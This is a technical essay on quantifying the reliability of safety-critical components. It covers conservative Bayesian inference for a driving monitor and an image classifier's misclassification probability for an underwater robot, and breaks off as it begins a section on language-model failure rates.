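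The result for failure-free tests takes only a few steps to derive. Let a be the prior confidence that the pfd is at most ε, the developers' target, and let b be the larger value that the assessor wants to claim as a bound. A component with pfd x handles n demands without failure with probability (1 − x)^n. The posterior confidence that the pfd is at most b is:

confidence = (weight at or below b) / (weight at or below b + weight above b)

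The weight of each possible pfd x is its prior probability multiplied by (1 − x)^n. The least favourable prior minimises the weight at or below b and maximises the weight above b.

- The probability a must lie somewhere between 0 and ε. Since (1 − x)^n falls as x rises, this probability contributes least when all of it is at ε.
- The remaining probability, 1 − a, lies above ε. Any of it between ε and b would support the claim, so the worst case puts all of it above b.
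- Above b, the values most likely to survive the tests are the lowest ones, so the worst case puts the remaining probability as close to b as possible.

This gives:

confidence = a(1 − ε)^n / [a(1 − ε)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the monitor meets its target of one failure in 100,000 demands (a = 0.9, ε = 0.00001), and the bound b is one failure in 10,000. The starting odds are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the tests must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.11. A monitor at the target has a 92.0% chance of completing 8,302 demands without failure, and one at the bound has a 43.6% chance. The ratio of these chances is 2.11, so about 8,300 failure-free demands are enough, compared with about 29,960 if the assessor relies on testing alone.

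| Prior confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 8,302 |
| 80% | 17,312 |
| 50% | 32,715 |
| 10% | 57,127 |

An assessor with less than about 56% prior confidence needs more tests than the zero-failure rule requires. The assessor also needs more tests when the claimed bound is close to the target, because a monitor with a pfd at the target and one with a pfd just above the bound then produce almost the same test results. No amount of testing supports a bound stricter than the target, since the assessor's statement allows for a pfd no better than ε.

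Zhao and colleagues apply the same formula to driverless cars. An assessor who is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the method for assessors of such vehicles and adds that all the tests must use the same software version.

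### What can justify 90% confidence

Much of the final confidence comes from the prior. Without it, 8,302 failure-free demands would give only about 56% confidence in a pfd below one in 10,000. If the evidence justified a prior confidence of only 50% instead of 90%, the guaranteed posterior confidence would fall from 95% to about 68%.

Earlier evidence could come from a track record. Zhao, Salako and their co-authors suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. If ten out of ten such systems had none, the calculation used earlier for reactor software would give about a 92% probability that the next one has none either. But showing with 95% confidence that just one earlier system had a pfd below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 failure-free demands, and the developer would need such evidence for all ten.

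Simplicity is another, as in the two-channel design described earlier. A monitor that only checks the distance ahead against a braking formula is much easier to verify than one that uses a neural network to recognise danger.

For neural networks, the 2020 safety framework by Zhao and colleagues draws the prior from evidence about development. It divides a network's error into three parts:

error = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error

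The Bayes error is the error that no classifier can avoid. The approximation error is the extra error of the best network with the chosen architecture, and the estimation error is the trained network's further error beyond that. If the best possible classifier is wrong on 0.1% of demands, the best network with the chosen architecture on 0.3%, and the trained network on 0.8%, then the Bayes error is 0.1%, the approximation error is 0.2%, and the estimation error is 0.5%.

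Each part of the error corresponds to a stage of development. Planning and data collection affect the Bayes error, the choice of architecture affects the approximation error, and training affects the estimation error. Good work at each stage may justify some confidence that the approximation and estimation errors are zero.

Dividing the error into three parts shows which evidence bears on each part, but does not yet quantify them. Nobody knows the best possible classifier for a realistic driving task, so developers cannot measure the parts separately, least of all to within one in 100,000. Good training practice is a reason to expect a small estimation error, but it does not show how small.

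Formal verification can come closer to giving a numerical bound. In the framework's simplified example, the possible inputs lie along a line, and a verification tool proves that the network's label stays the same within a certain distance of each tested input. If the labels in these intervals are correct and the intervals cover all but a fraction ε of the operational profile, the pfd is at most ε. However, the tool might have a bug, or two neighbouring inputs might need different labels. The assessor expresses these doubts as 1 − a. Zhao and his co-authors call measuring the confidence a rigorously an open challenge.

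A prior still depends heavily on expert judgement, which is difficult to express as a probability. Bishop, Bloomfield and their colleagues report that even one or two points of a prior are hard to obtain from experts. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal interview methods like those nuclear risk analysts used for the NUREG-1150 study of American reactors. They say these methods make a judgement more open and less biased, but accept that the methods do not uncover a single correct prior.

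CBI therefore reduces the subjective part of the assessment without removing it. A regulator can challenge one stated figure of 90% much more easily than the shape of a whole curve. Assessors can also report the required number of demands for several values of a, as in the table. If the claim holds across the range that reasonable experts would accept, the experts do not have to agree on one value. Assessors must avoid counting evidence twice, so simulation results that helped to justify the value of a should not appear again among the n test demands.

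### One failure after a clean record

In Salako and Muhammad's first scenario, the monitor has not failed. The assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 1.09 × 10^-10 and wants 95% confidence in a weaker bound. They calculate how many demands are needed in four cases, which depend on whether the log records failure types and whether the assessor sets a minimum for the total pfd or for P and Q separately.

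All four cases give the same number of demands, because the probability of handling n demands without failure, (1 − P − Q)^n, depends only on the sum of P and Q. The split between false alarms and misses makes no difference until a failure occurs. For a bound 100 times weaker than the target, the number is about 69 million.

In the second scenario, the monitor reaches 95% confidence and then fails on the next demand. The table shows how many more failure-free demands would restore 95% confidence in the earlier example, where the monitor had handled 8,302 demands. It assumes a minimum total pfd of two in a billion, or one in a billion for each failure type.

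| Failure type in the log | Minimum set by the assessor | Further failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | Total pfd, or each type | about 107,000 |
| Recorded | Each type | about 128,000 |
| Recorded | Total pfd only | No number is enough |

Recovery is impossible in the last case because the assessor said that the monitor probably meets its target, but not how its failures divide between the two types. Suppose the failure was a false alarm. Under one prior consistent with the assessor's statement, a monitor that meets the target never raises false alarms, so all its rare failures are misses. A single false alarm then proves that the monitor does not meet the target. The posterior probability that it does falls to zero, and later successes cannot raise it.

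Setting a minimum for each type excludes that prior. If even a good monitor raises a false alarm at least once in a billion demands, a false alarm is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good, but not proof. Having a minimum matters more than its size, since lowering it by a factor of a million, from one in a billion to one in a million billion, only roughly doubles the number of further demands, from about 128,000 to about 281,000.

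So after a failure, the assessor benefits from evidence that the monitor is imperfect in both ways. Salako and Muhammad suggest taking this evidence from the record of similar classifiers. For example, they cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets in which errors persisted. Error rates in such comparisons are far above one in a billion, so a minimum error rate that low is easy to believe if the monitor's task and conditions are similar enough.

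### Logs that omit the failure type

The same table shows how a less detailed log can support a more optimistic claim. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed once calculates that about 107,000 further demands will restore confidence. If the log had recorded that the failure was a false alarm, the same assessor, with the same beliefs about the total pfd, would have found that no number of further demands was enough.

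This happens even though the assessor used CBI both times. For any single prior, the confidence after a failure of unknown type is a weighted average of the confidence after a false alarm and the confidence after a miss, so it cannot be lower than both. CBI finds the worst prior for the evidence it receives, so its guarantee for an unspecified failure does not extend to what the assessor would have concluded from a fuller log.

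When the assessor sets a minimum for each type, the difference in this example is modest, 128,000 demands against 107,000. The difference grows with the length of the failure-free record. In Salako and Muhammad's example, after about 900 billion failure-free demands and one failure, an assessor who knows the type needs around 10 trillion more demands, roughly 1,000 times as many as one who doesn't. No monitor is likely to see that many demands, so in practice the impossible case matters more than the large ratio.

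If old logs don't record whether each failure was a false alarm or a miss, the assessor can work out the worst case for every possible division of the failures between the two types and report the lowest confidence. With two failures of unknown type, the possibilities are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. This method is conservative, but if the assessor has set a minimum only for the total, that confidence is zero. For a new monitor, it is better to record the type of each failure from the start, along with the sensor data engineers will need to reconstruct each intervention.

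### Predicting the next demands

A passenger may care more about whether the monitor will work throughout the next journey than about a bound on the pfd. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this version of the problem in general form. The assessor divides the possible pfds into intervals and assigns a probability to each. Given the numbers of successes and failures observed, the method finds the lowest probability, consistent with those beliefs, that the next m demands will occur without failure.

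The least favourable prior again puts all of each interval's probability at a single point, often at one end of the interval. Sometimes the worst point lies inside the interval, because a higher pfd makes failure in the next m demands more likely but also makes it less likely that the component would have survived the tests.

Salako and Muhammad compare this method with the uniform prior that Littlewood and Wright used for reactor software, under which 4,602 failure-free demands were enough for a 99% probability of no failure in the next 46. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to a pfd below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The least favourable prior that matches these three probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free demands, so the detailed shape of the uniform prior had reduced the required testing by about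 42,000 demands. After one failure, the required totals are 9,229 demands with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the least favourable one.

The tenfold difference is not typical of CBI. These intervals take their probabilities from the uniform prior, which is extremely pessimistic and gives a 99.99% probability that the pfd is above one in 10,000. An assessor with good evidence from development would start with much more favourable probabilities.

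The 2025 paper also states that, when predicting future demands, an assessor can recover from a failure only after setting a middle interval of pfds for components that are very good but not perfect. If the assessor has divided the possible pfds into only two intervals, any failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero. Under the least favourable prior, the good component is perfect, so a failure rules it out and leaves only a component that may fail almost every time.

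The upper end of that middle interval then limits the probability that testing can guarantee. If it is one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of no failure in the next 46 demands can never exceed 0.999^46, or about 95.5%, however many successes follow the failure. A 99% requirement can be met only if the upper end is below about one in 4,600.

### Where the worst case is too pessimistic, and where it is not pessimistic enough

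A critic can reasonably object that nobody holds the least favourable prior, which CBI selects based on the test results. Under the prior used after a false alarm, good monitors never raise false alarms, and under the one used after a miss, they never miss. Salako and Muhammad do not ask assessors to adopt these beliefs. They argue that doubts based on them are still justified, because an assessor could have held such beliefs without contradicting anything the assessor had said.

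They apply the same reasoning when the guaranteed probability of success is zero. In their 2025 paper, they call it misguided to dismiss this result as too conservative, because the method can be only as pessimistic as the assessor's limited beliefs allow. If zero seems absurd, the assessor probably knows something more and should state it. This is a good answer when that knowledge is easy to quantify. In the example with one recorded failure, raising the minimum for each type from one in a billion to one in a million reduces the total number of demands from about 136,000 to about 59,000.

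The case for conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is less convincing when the assessor's earlier knowledge is real but vague, and a favourable belief can then increase the amount of testing required. After one failure, testing alone would support a probability of failure on demand below one in 10,000 with about 47,000 demands in total, whereas CBI requires 136,000 if the assessor began with 90% confidence in a much better monitor. In their 2020 study of operational testing, Zhao and colleagues find a larger effect for driverless cars. To claim a death rate 20% below the human rate after 43 deaths, the fleet must drive about 79 billion miles under CBI, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior.

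These results are best read as a stress test. A claim that passes relies only on what the assessor has stated. If a claim fails, the component may still be safe, and the assessor can use the least favourable prior to see which further evidence would help most.

Bishop, Bloomfield and their colleagues found the conservatism "very unforgiving" until the assessor has extensive failure-free evidence. In the monitor example, such evidence can help quickly. If the assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is at most one in 100,000 and has no test results, the highest possible average pfd is about 0.1, because there may be a 10% chance that the monitor always fails. After 8,302 failure-free demands, the highest possible average is about 0.000015.

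CBI can also be less cautious than it looks if the assessor reuses a least favourable prior for a different question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound is not the one that gives the highest average pfd. After only 100 failure-free demands, the first prior gives an average pfd of about 0.00002, while the true worst case is about 0.0004, 20 times higher. Zhao, Salako and their co-authors warn that such mistakes always make the result too optimistic.

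*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) raises a broader objection. Models with a single failure probability, including the usual form of CBI, treat all miles as alike. But a clean record built mainly on quiet motorways in good weather may reveal little about how safely a car drives on city streets in snow. Popov's alternative gives each set of conditions its own failure probability and treats the frequency of those conditions as uncertain. In examples he calls contrived, driving without an accident can raise the predicted risk. This could happen, for example, if the assessor learned from the drive that dangerous conditions were more common than expected.

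Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI would have remained conservative in Popov's examples if it had taken the operating conditions into account. That is true, but the assessor must then choose a sufficiently detailed model, and CBI does not check that choice. Their own example deals with part of the problem by limiting the claim to one set of conditions. The assessor then needs separate evidence for each of rain, darkness and higher speeds.

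CBI also relies on the assessor's assumption of independence. Salako and Muhammad find that if the assessor has any doubt about this assumption, the worst-case confidence first rises and then falls towards zero as the clean record grows, because a long clean record may reflect only a long spell of easy driving.

They also leave oracle errors out of their model. For a monitor with a claimed pfd of one in 10,000, these could easily outnumber the real failures. If the oracle wrongly marks one correct decision in 1,000 as a failure, the log will contain at least ten mistaken failures for every real one. Missed failures would make the record look too good, as they would for the reactor software.

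## An underwater robot's image classifier: from input regions to a failure probability

Autonomous underwater robots inspect pipelines, wind farm cables and other equipment that a collision could damage. Dong and colleagues study a simulated robot that follows a planned route, recognises objects along the way and parks in a docking cage. A neural network called YOLOv3 detects six kinds of object in the camera images: the docking cage, a pipe, an oil barrel, a floating ball, a gas tank and a gas canister.

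Dong and colleagues start with the robot's mission and work out what the classifier must achieve, whereas the assessor of the driving monitor started with a target for the component. They then estimate the classifier's failure probability by dividing the possible inputs into small regions and testing inside each one, instead of only counting errors on a sample of images.

### From mission risk to a target for the classifier

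The mission's safety requirements include not missing an important object, not hitting anything, and keeping a set minimum distance from objects.

To find out what could violate these requirements, the engineers carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A team of experts examines each part of the system, using guide words such as "no", "too late" or "wrong value" to imagine how it could deviate from its design. For the data that flows from the object detector to the path planner, "wrong value" means a misclassification. The robot might then steer erratically, come too close to a pipe, hit it or fail to inspect it. Possible countermeasures include acoustic guidance as a second sensing method, a rule to keep well away when uncertain, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects.

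*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same robot more fully. It traces misclassification back to the network's development, for example to people mislabelling training images. One countermeasure is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above X, a threshold the paper leaves unspecified. A HAZOP can show that the system needs such a threshold, but not what its value should be.

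A fault tree, a diagram that links component failures to an accident through logical gates, can supply it. At an AND gate, the failure above happens only if all the failures below do, and at an OR gate, any one is enough. Engineers can calculate the accident's probability from those of the component failures, or start with a tolerable accident probability and divide it among the components.

To illustrate the division with invented figures, suppose the operator tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance per mission that the robot comes too close to an object, and the engineers reserve half of that for causes other than misclassification. A misclassification leads to danger only if the acoustic guidance also fails to correct the robot, which happens one time in 50. The classifier may then misclassify an object on 0.0005/0.02, or 2.5%, of missions. If the robot meets 25 objects per mission, the target is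 about one misclassification in 1,000 objects.

This calculation multiplies the two probabilities at the AND gate, so it assumes the failures are independent. If a cloud of bubbles can interfere with both the camera and the acoustic sensor, the guidance might fail half the time when the classifier is wrong. The target then falls to one in 25,000. Under the zero-failure rule, 95% confidence would require about 75,000 failure-free inputs instead of 3,000.

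The tolerable risk at the top of the tree still has to be set. Dong and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of the human divers and remote operators who do the work now, much as the aircraft industry started from historical accident rates. They warn that these data may be lacking and urge the industry to collect them. Their safety argument gives the classifier's target only as a symbol, P_req, so there is no stated figure to compare the robot's results with.

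### What counts as an input

Dong and colleagues measure the classifier's reliability by its probability of misclassification per random input (pmi). This is the classifier's probability of failure on demand (pfd), written as an integral over inputs instead of a sum because they treat pixel values as continuous.

The network can process up to 100 images a second, and successive images are nearly identical, so they are far from independent trials. Dong and colleagues therefore count one input per object, the image in which the object first becomes large enough to recognise.

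Dong and colleagues also separate classification from the detector's three other jobs, which are to locate the object accurately, notice it in time and keep track of it afterwards. The pmi covers none of these. A robot that correctly names a pipe but misjudges where it is could still hit it, so the fault tree needs separate targets for these jobs, which they leave to future work.

### The four steps of the assessment

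The method is easiest to follow on a problem that Siemens Mobility set as a public challenge. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and a network must sort the points into two classes. Dong and colleagues count both kinds of error, although if the classes stood for red and green traffic lights, calling a red light green would be dangerous and the opposite error would only cause delay.

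Dong and colleagues first divide the square into 250 × 250 cells, or 62,500 in all. Each cell must be small enough to have only one correct label. To ensure this, they rely on r-separation, the property that inputs with different correct labels are always at least 2r apart. They estimate r from the data as 0.004013. Each cell is 0.004 wide, so two points in the same cell are too close to belong to different classes.

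The second step is to estimate how much of the operational profile falls in each cell. Kernel density estimation places a small smooth hump on every collected data point and adds up the humps. To measure the uncertainty, Dong and colleagues draw new datasets at random from the original one, refit the profile to each and see how much the results vary. This variation reflects the limited number of points but does not measure any difference between the collected data and real use, because every redrawn dataset comes from the same collection.

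In the third step, they draw random points within each cell and estimate the fraction that the network misclassifies. They take the cell's correct label from the labelled data point inside it, if there is one. Otherwise, they use the label that the network gives most often inside the cell.

The last step combines the results. If cell i holds a share Op_i of the profile and the network misclassifies a fraction λ_i of it, then:

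pmi = sum over all cells of Op_i × λ_i

A cell with 0.0001 of the profile and a 3% error rate adds 0.000003 to the total. Both numbers are estimates, and if their errors are independent, the variance of the product is:

Var(Op_i × λ_i) = Op_i² × Var(λ_i) + λ_i² × Var(Op_i) + Var(Op_i) × Var(λ_i)

Adding these variances gives the variance of the pmi. Dong and colleagues treat the total as approximately normal, so the 97.5% upper bound should be the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

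They state the assumptions openly. There are six behind these steps and a seventh for images:

1. Inputs with different correct labels are at least 2r apart.
2. The collected data represent the operational profile.
3. A labelled data point gives the correct label for its whole cell.
4. In an empty cell, the network's most common answer is correct.
5. All inputs within a cell are equally likely.
6. The estimates of Op_i and λ_i are independent, both of each other and between cells.
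7. When assessors can test only a sample of regions, the choice of sample is the main source of uncertainty, and they can ignore the rest.

### Why the estimate is lower than the test error

The table gives the results for the Siemens example and two similar datasets, one sparse and one dense. The equal-weight average is what the pmi would be if every cell were equally likely. The last column gives the bound recalculated assuming the figures headed "variance" really are variances.

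| Dataset | Test error | Equal-weight average | Estimated pmi | "Variance" | Published 97.5% bound | Recalculated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | about 0.0088 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | about 0.0156 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | about 0.0080 |

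In the Siemens example, the network misclassified 1.8% of the test points, but the estimated pmi is 0.49%, with an upper bound barely above it. The test error is higher than the published bound in all three rows.

According to Dong and colleagues, the estimate exceeds the equal-weight average because errors cluster along the border between the two classes, in the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common. They attribute the gap between the average and the test error to the two-dimensional data, because networks are much more robust to small disturbances on such data than on images.

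That second explanation is not enough. If the test points come from the operational profile, the test error is an estimate of the pmi, however robust the network is, and the two figures should differ only by chance. With 500 test points, for instance, an error of 0.0180 would mean nine mistakes. If the pmi were 0.0049, the expected number would be between two and three, and nine or more would occur in only about one in 1,000 such tests.

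The labelling of empty cells probably accounts for much of the gap. Suppose the network is wrong about 80% of an empty cell. The wrong label then wins the vote, and the method records an error rate of 20%. If the network is wrong about the whole cell, the method records no errors at all. So in empty cells the calculation measures how consistent the network is, not how accurate. Dong and colleagues illustrate why consistency is not enough with a classifier that answers "dog" to everything, yet under this vote that classifier would get a perfect score in an empty cell.

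Cells with labelled points may not help much either. In the Siemens example, the collected points are the training set, on which the network's error is only 0.0005. If the labels come from those points, the method's most thorough checks are near inputs the network has already learned to classify.

The other two datasets fit this explanation. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the test error is nearly ten times the estimated pmi on the sparse dataset, compared with about 3.7 times in the Siemens example and 1.5 times on the dense dataset. The humps of the density estimate also spread probability away from crowded areas such as the border, which could contribute to the gap. The published figures do not separate these effects.

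Dong and colleagues accept that the vote is a strong assumption if the network performs badly across whole regions, and suggest paying people to label more data. An assessor could draw empty cells at random according to the profile and ask people to check the vote. If about 3,000 checks found no wrong labels, the assessor could claim with 95% confidence that wrongly labelled cells hold less than 0.001 of the profile. But 3,000 labelled inputs without a misclassification would also support a pmi below 0.001 directly, without using cells. The method therefore saves human labels mostly by trusting the vote.

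### The column headed "variance"

The published bounds fit the formula only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations. In the Siemens example, 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 gives the published 0.004899. If 0.000004 were the variance, the standard deviation would be 0.002 and the bound about 0.0088. The bounds in the other two rows also fit this reading, within rounding.

Either the heading is wrong, which would be harmless, or somebody forgot to take the square root, which would make the bounds far too low. A wrong heading is more likely, given the size of the numbers. The equal-weight average of 0.002982 is equivalent to about 186 completely misclassified cells, each with about 0.000026 of the profile. Even if the estimate of each share could be off by as much as the share itself, independent errors would give the total a standard deviation of about 0.000026 × √186, or 0.0004,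 which is much less than 0.002.

The errors in neighbouring cells are probably not independent, because the cells get their shares from the same humps. If one share is too high, the next probably is too. If the errors in all 186 cells were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be about 14 times larger than under independence. Dong and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is hard to justify, though common in models of this type. Correcting it here would raise the bound only to about 0.0050, still far below the test error.

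The interval is narrow because it covers only the random variation in fitting the profile and in drawing points within cells. It would be just as narrow if half the empty cells had the wrong label or the data came from the wrong place. Drawing more points in each cell would narrow it further without correcting either problem.

### From a square to images

Each of the robot's images has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 196,608 dimensions. Dividing each dimension into just two parts would produce 2^196,608 cells, a number with more than 59,000 digits.

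Dong and colleagues therefore change the method. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, reduces each image to eight numbers. They fit the operational profile to these eight numbers, which describe an image's main features better than its separate pixels do. They then turn the compressed points back into images, and around each image they define a region in which every pixel value can change by up to a fixed radius, 0.06 for the robot. Since they cannot test every region, they choose k of them at random and calculate a weighted average:

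pmi ≈ (sum of w_i × λ_i) / (sum of w_i)

Here w_i is the estimated profile density at region i, and λ_i is the fraction of the region that the network misclassifies.

Testing regions shows what small disturbances do to the network, which a few thousand clean images may not. This is a better reason for the added complexity than one the paper gives, that ordinary statistical testing would need a very large sample because there are so many possible images. The zero-failure rule has no term for the number of possible inputs, so it requires the same number of tests whether an input has two dimensions or 196,608.

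### Local robustness as evidence of reliability

Researchers call a network robust around an image if small changes to the image do not alter its answer. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a survey of methods for measuring this, reports that most earlier work looks for the worst case. Researchers check whether any small change causes an error, how large a change must be to cause one, or which change does the most damage. These questions suit security, where an attacker looks for the worst change. Probabilistic robustness is the fraction of random small changes that leave the answer the same. It suits reliability better because sensor noise is not chosen to cause errors.

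Dong and colleagues tested two networks on an image from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The first had ordinary training, and the second had adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to cause errors. The first network misclassified about 42% of randomly changed versions of the image within a radius of 0.1. The estimated rate for the second was about 2 in 10^22. A formal verification tool, which is used to try to prove that a region contains no errors, could not verify either network, so its results did not show how different they were.

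The estimate of 2 in 10^22 comes from adaptive multilevel splitting, because an event that rare is too rare to observe by drawing changes at random. The method measures what fraction of the changes that pass one intermediate threshold also pass the next, and multiplies these fractions.

Robustness is evidence for a pmi only when the network's stable answer is also correct and robustness is averaged over the operational profile. According to the survey, the random changes must also resemble those in real use, the errors must correspond to failures of the whole system, and the uncertainty must carry through to the claim about the system. Zhao, who also co-wrote the robot study, calls meeting these conditions rigorously an open problem. Dong and colleagues also think their results could provide the prior belief that conservative Bayesian inference needs.

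Choosing different random changes can reverse a conclusion. The next table compares test error with the estimated pmi for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Data | Training | Test error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

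On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubles the test error but cuts the estimated pmi by more than two-thirds. The ordinary network is therefore the better choice for clean images, and the adversarially trained network is better for images with heavy random noise. The pmi is a fair summary only if the noise within each region matches the noise the camera will produce.

The MNIST figures raise a different doubt, because the choice of weights alone changes the ordinary network's estimated pmi by a factor of 50 or more. The estimate is about 50 times lower than the network's test error, but Dong and colleagues report that the average with equal weights is higher than the test error.

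The density weights may count common images twice. If the collected images already occur in the proportions of real use, as the second assumption requires, choosing among them at random already favours common ones, and weighting by density favours them again. Suppose 90% of inputs are of an easy type that the network never gets wrong, and 10% are of a hard type that it gets wrong one time in ten. The pmi is 0.01. If the two types take up equal space, so that their densities are in the ratio 9 to 1, the weighted average is:

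(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0012

That is about eight times too low. The weights would be right if the regions covered the input space evenly, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that building them from collected data can introduce bias.

Uneven weights also make the result less precise than it appears, because the variance formula divides by k − 1 no matter how uneven they are. If one of 100 regions has a weight of 100 and the others each have a weight of 1, the weighted average is about as precise as an average over four equally weighted regions.

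### Results for the robot and a ground vehicle

For the underwater robot, Dong and colleagues plot the estimated pmi against the number of sampled regions without singling out a final value. The profile is fairly flat, so the weights make little difference. Dong and colleagues report that adversarial training makes the network more robust and that their method detects the improvement.

The detector's average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms, also shows how the network performs on each object, though it does not equal one minus the pmi. On test data, the average over the six objects is 0.917 with ordinary training and 0.854 with adversarial training. The docking cage has the largest drop, from 0.911 to 0.715.

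That fall matters because the mission requires safe docking. A single pmi for all six objects can improve while the classifier gets worse at recognising the one object that a safety requirement depends on. Because the HAZOP requirement is for a minimum reliability on critical objects, each of those objects needs its own pmi, just as the eye-screening trial needed a separate figure for diseased patients.

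The second robot, Jackal, is a real, small wheeled vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training did more damage here. Average precision on test data fell from 0.988 to 0.801 overall, and from 0.990 to 0.520 for the one-way sign. Dong and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy on ordinary images can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the classifier less reliable. They sum up reliability as generalisation (performance on new inputs) multiplied by robustness. This formula is a useful reminder that both matter, but it should not be used for calculations.

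They also tried the method on CORONET, a tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. CORONET has only 11 inputs, so they could check the result against an estimate from 100,000 simple random samples, and the two agreed. This is good evidence that the sampling works in a small problem, but weaker evidence that the method works for images, where the compression, the weights and the labels are the harder parts.

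Dong and colleagues doubt that any method with weaker assumptions is as rigorous as theirs. Plain testing on labelled images from real use makes fewer assumptions, since it doesn't require r-separation, a vote or a model of the noise. But it needs a representative sample and a reliable oracle, and it would reveal little about disturbances absent from the sample. The two methods work best together. If their results differ as much as they do in the Siemens example, the assessor should find out why before relying on the lower figure.

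### Inputs outside the expected distribution

Both methods depend on the second assumption, that the data represent future use. The robot's training images came from a large simulated pool and its test missions took place in a smaller simulated tank, whereas the sea has silt, waves and changing light. Dong and colleagues planned trials in a real tank, and accept that a simulation must be demonstrably realistic, cover enough situations and be supported by some real-world testing.

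They suggest several ways to get a better profile. The images need no labels for this purpose, so engineers can use recordings from earlier missions, give more weight to conditions that are rare in the recordings but common in the planned use, and add simulated images. Once the robot is at work, images from its camera can keep the profile up to date, and a statistical test can raise an alarm if the inputs suddenly change, though some of the changed inputs will already have reached the classifier by then.

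Testing small regions gives little protection against such changes. Random noise alters each of the 196,608 values in the robot's images independently by up to 0.06, so the changes almost cancel out and the average brightness hardly ever shifts by even 0.001. Dimmer light lowers nearly all the values together, so a network can pass every test within its regions and still fail at dusk. Dong and colleagues recognise that natural variations such as lighting may follow a different distribution from their uniform noise.

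*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) was an early attempt to measure the effect of such changes. Lohn first compared ordinary error rates with safety integrity levels. The best image classifiers of the time failed on more than one image in 100, even when the images were like their training data. A system that examines ten images a second and may fail only once in 1,000 hours would need an accuracy of about 0.99999997.

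Lohn then altered 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large public collection, in ten ways and at ten strengths, and ran five networks on them. The changes included blur, noise, darkening, brightening and blocks that hid part of the picture. Performance usually declined gradually as the changes grew stronger. Many small blocks did more harm than one large block covering about the same area. No network was best under every kind of change; Inception, for example, was relatively stable under noise but did badly when the images became darker or brighter.

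The five networks are now old, and their accuracy is weak evidence about current ones. Lohn's conclusion that AI is "not so brittle" also needs care in a safety claim, because a decline in accuracy from 99.9% to 95% means 50 times as many failures, even though it looks small on a graph.

His proposal for dealing with this is still useful. He suggests safety levels for unfamiliar inputs, from inputs like the training data to those very far from it, with an expected frequency and a required performance at each level. Invented figures for the underwater robot show how an assessor could combine them:

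| Water | Share of inputs | Misclassification probability | Contribution to pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98.9% | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| Cloudy | 1% | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| Very cloudy | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.00050 |

The total is about 0.002, and half of it comes from conditions that make up just over 1% of inputs. If cloudy water became ten times as common, and clear water correspondingly less common, the pmi would rise to about 0.0064. An assessor needs the separate rows to recalculate the pmi for a new site, and the calculation assumes that the classifier's performance in each kind of water stays the same. The last rows are hard to fill in because nobody knows how often conditions that haven't yet been encountered will occur.

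*Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) extends an established process for arguing that machine learning is safe in autonomous systems, on the grounds that the process doesn't adequately cover changes such as frost or dimmer light. The extended process requires a component's performance to stay "reasonably unaffected" by such changes. To turn this into a probabilistic claim, an assessor has to define what is reasonable, for example that the pmi may at most double when the light falls by half.

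Another option is to detect unfamiliar inputs and stop trusting the classifier on them. Lohn points out that this is not enough for a system with no safe alternative, such as a car with a sleeping passenger and no steering wheel. The underwater robot has an alternative, since it can keep its distance when uncertain, but it cannot dock that way. The detector can also miss unfamiliar images. If engineers want to count this protection in the fault tree, they need to measure the probability of a miss on the kinds of image for which they have the least data.

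## Language models: estimating very rare failures

Unlike the underwater robot's classifier, which always gives the same label to the same image, a language model can answer the same prompt (the text a user sends) safely one time and dangerously the next. An assessor can therefore consider two probabilities. The first, F(x), is the probability of failure on a fixed prompt x. The second, the probability of failure on demand (pfd), is the average of F(x) over the prompts that users send.

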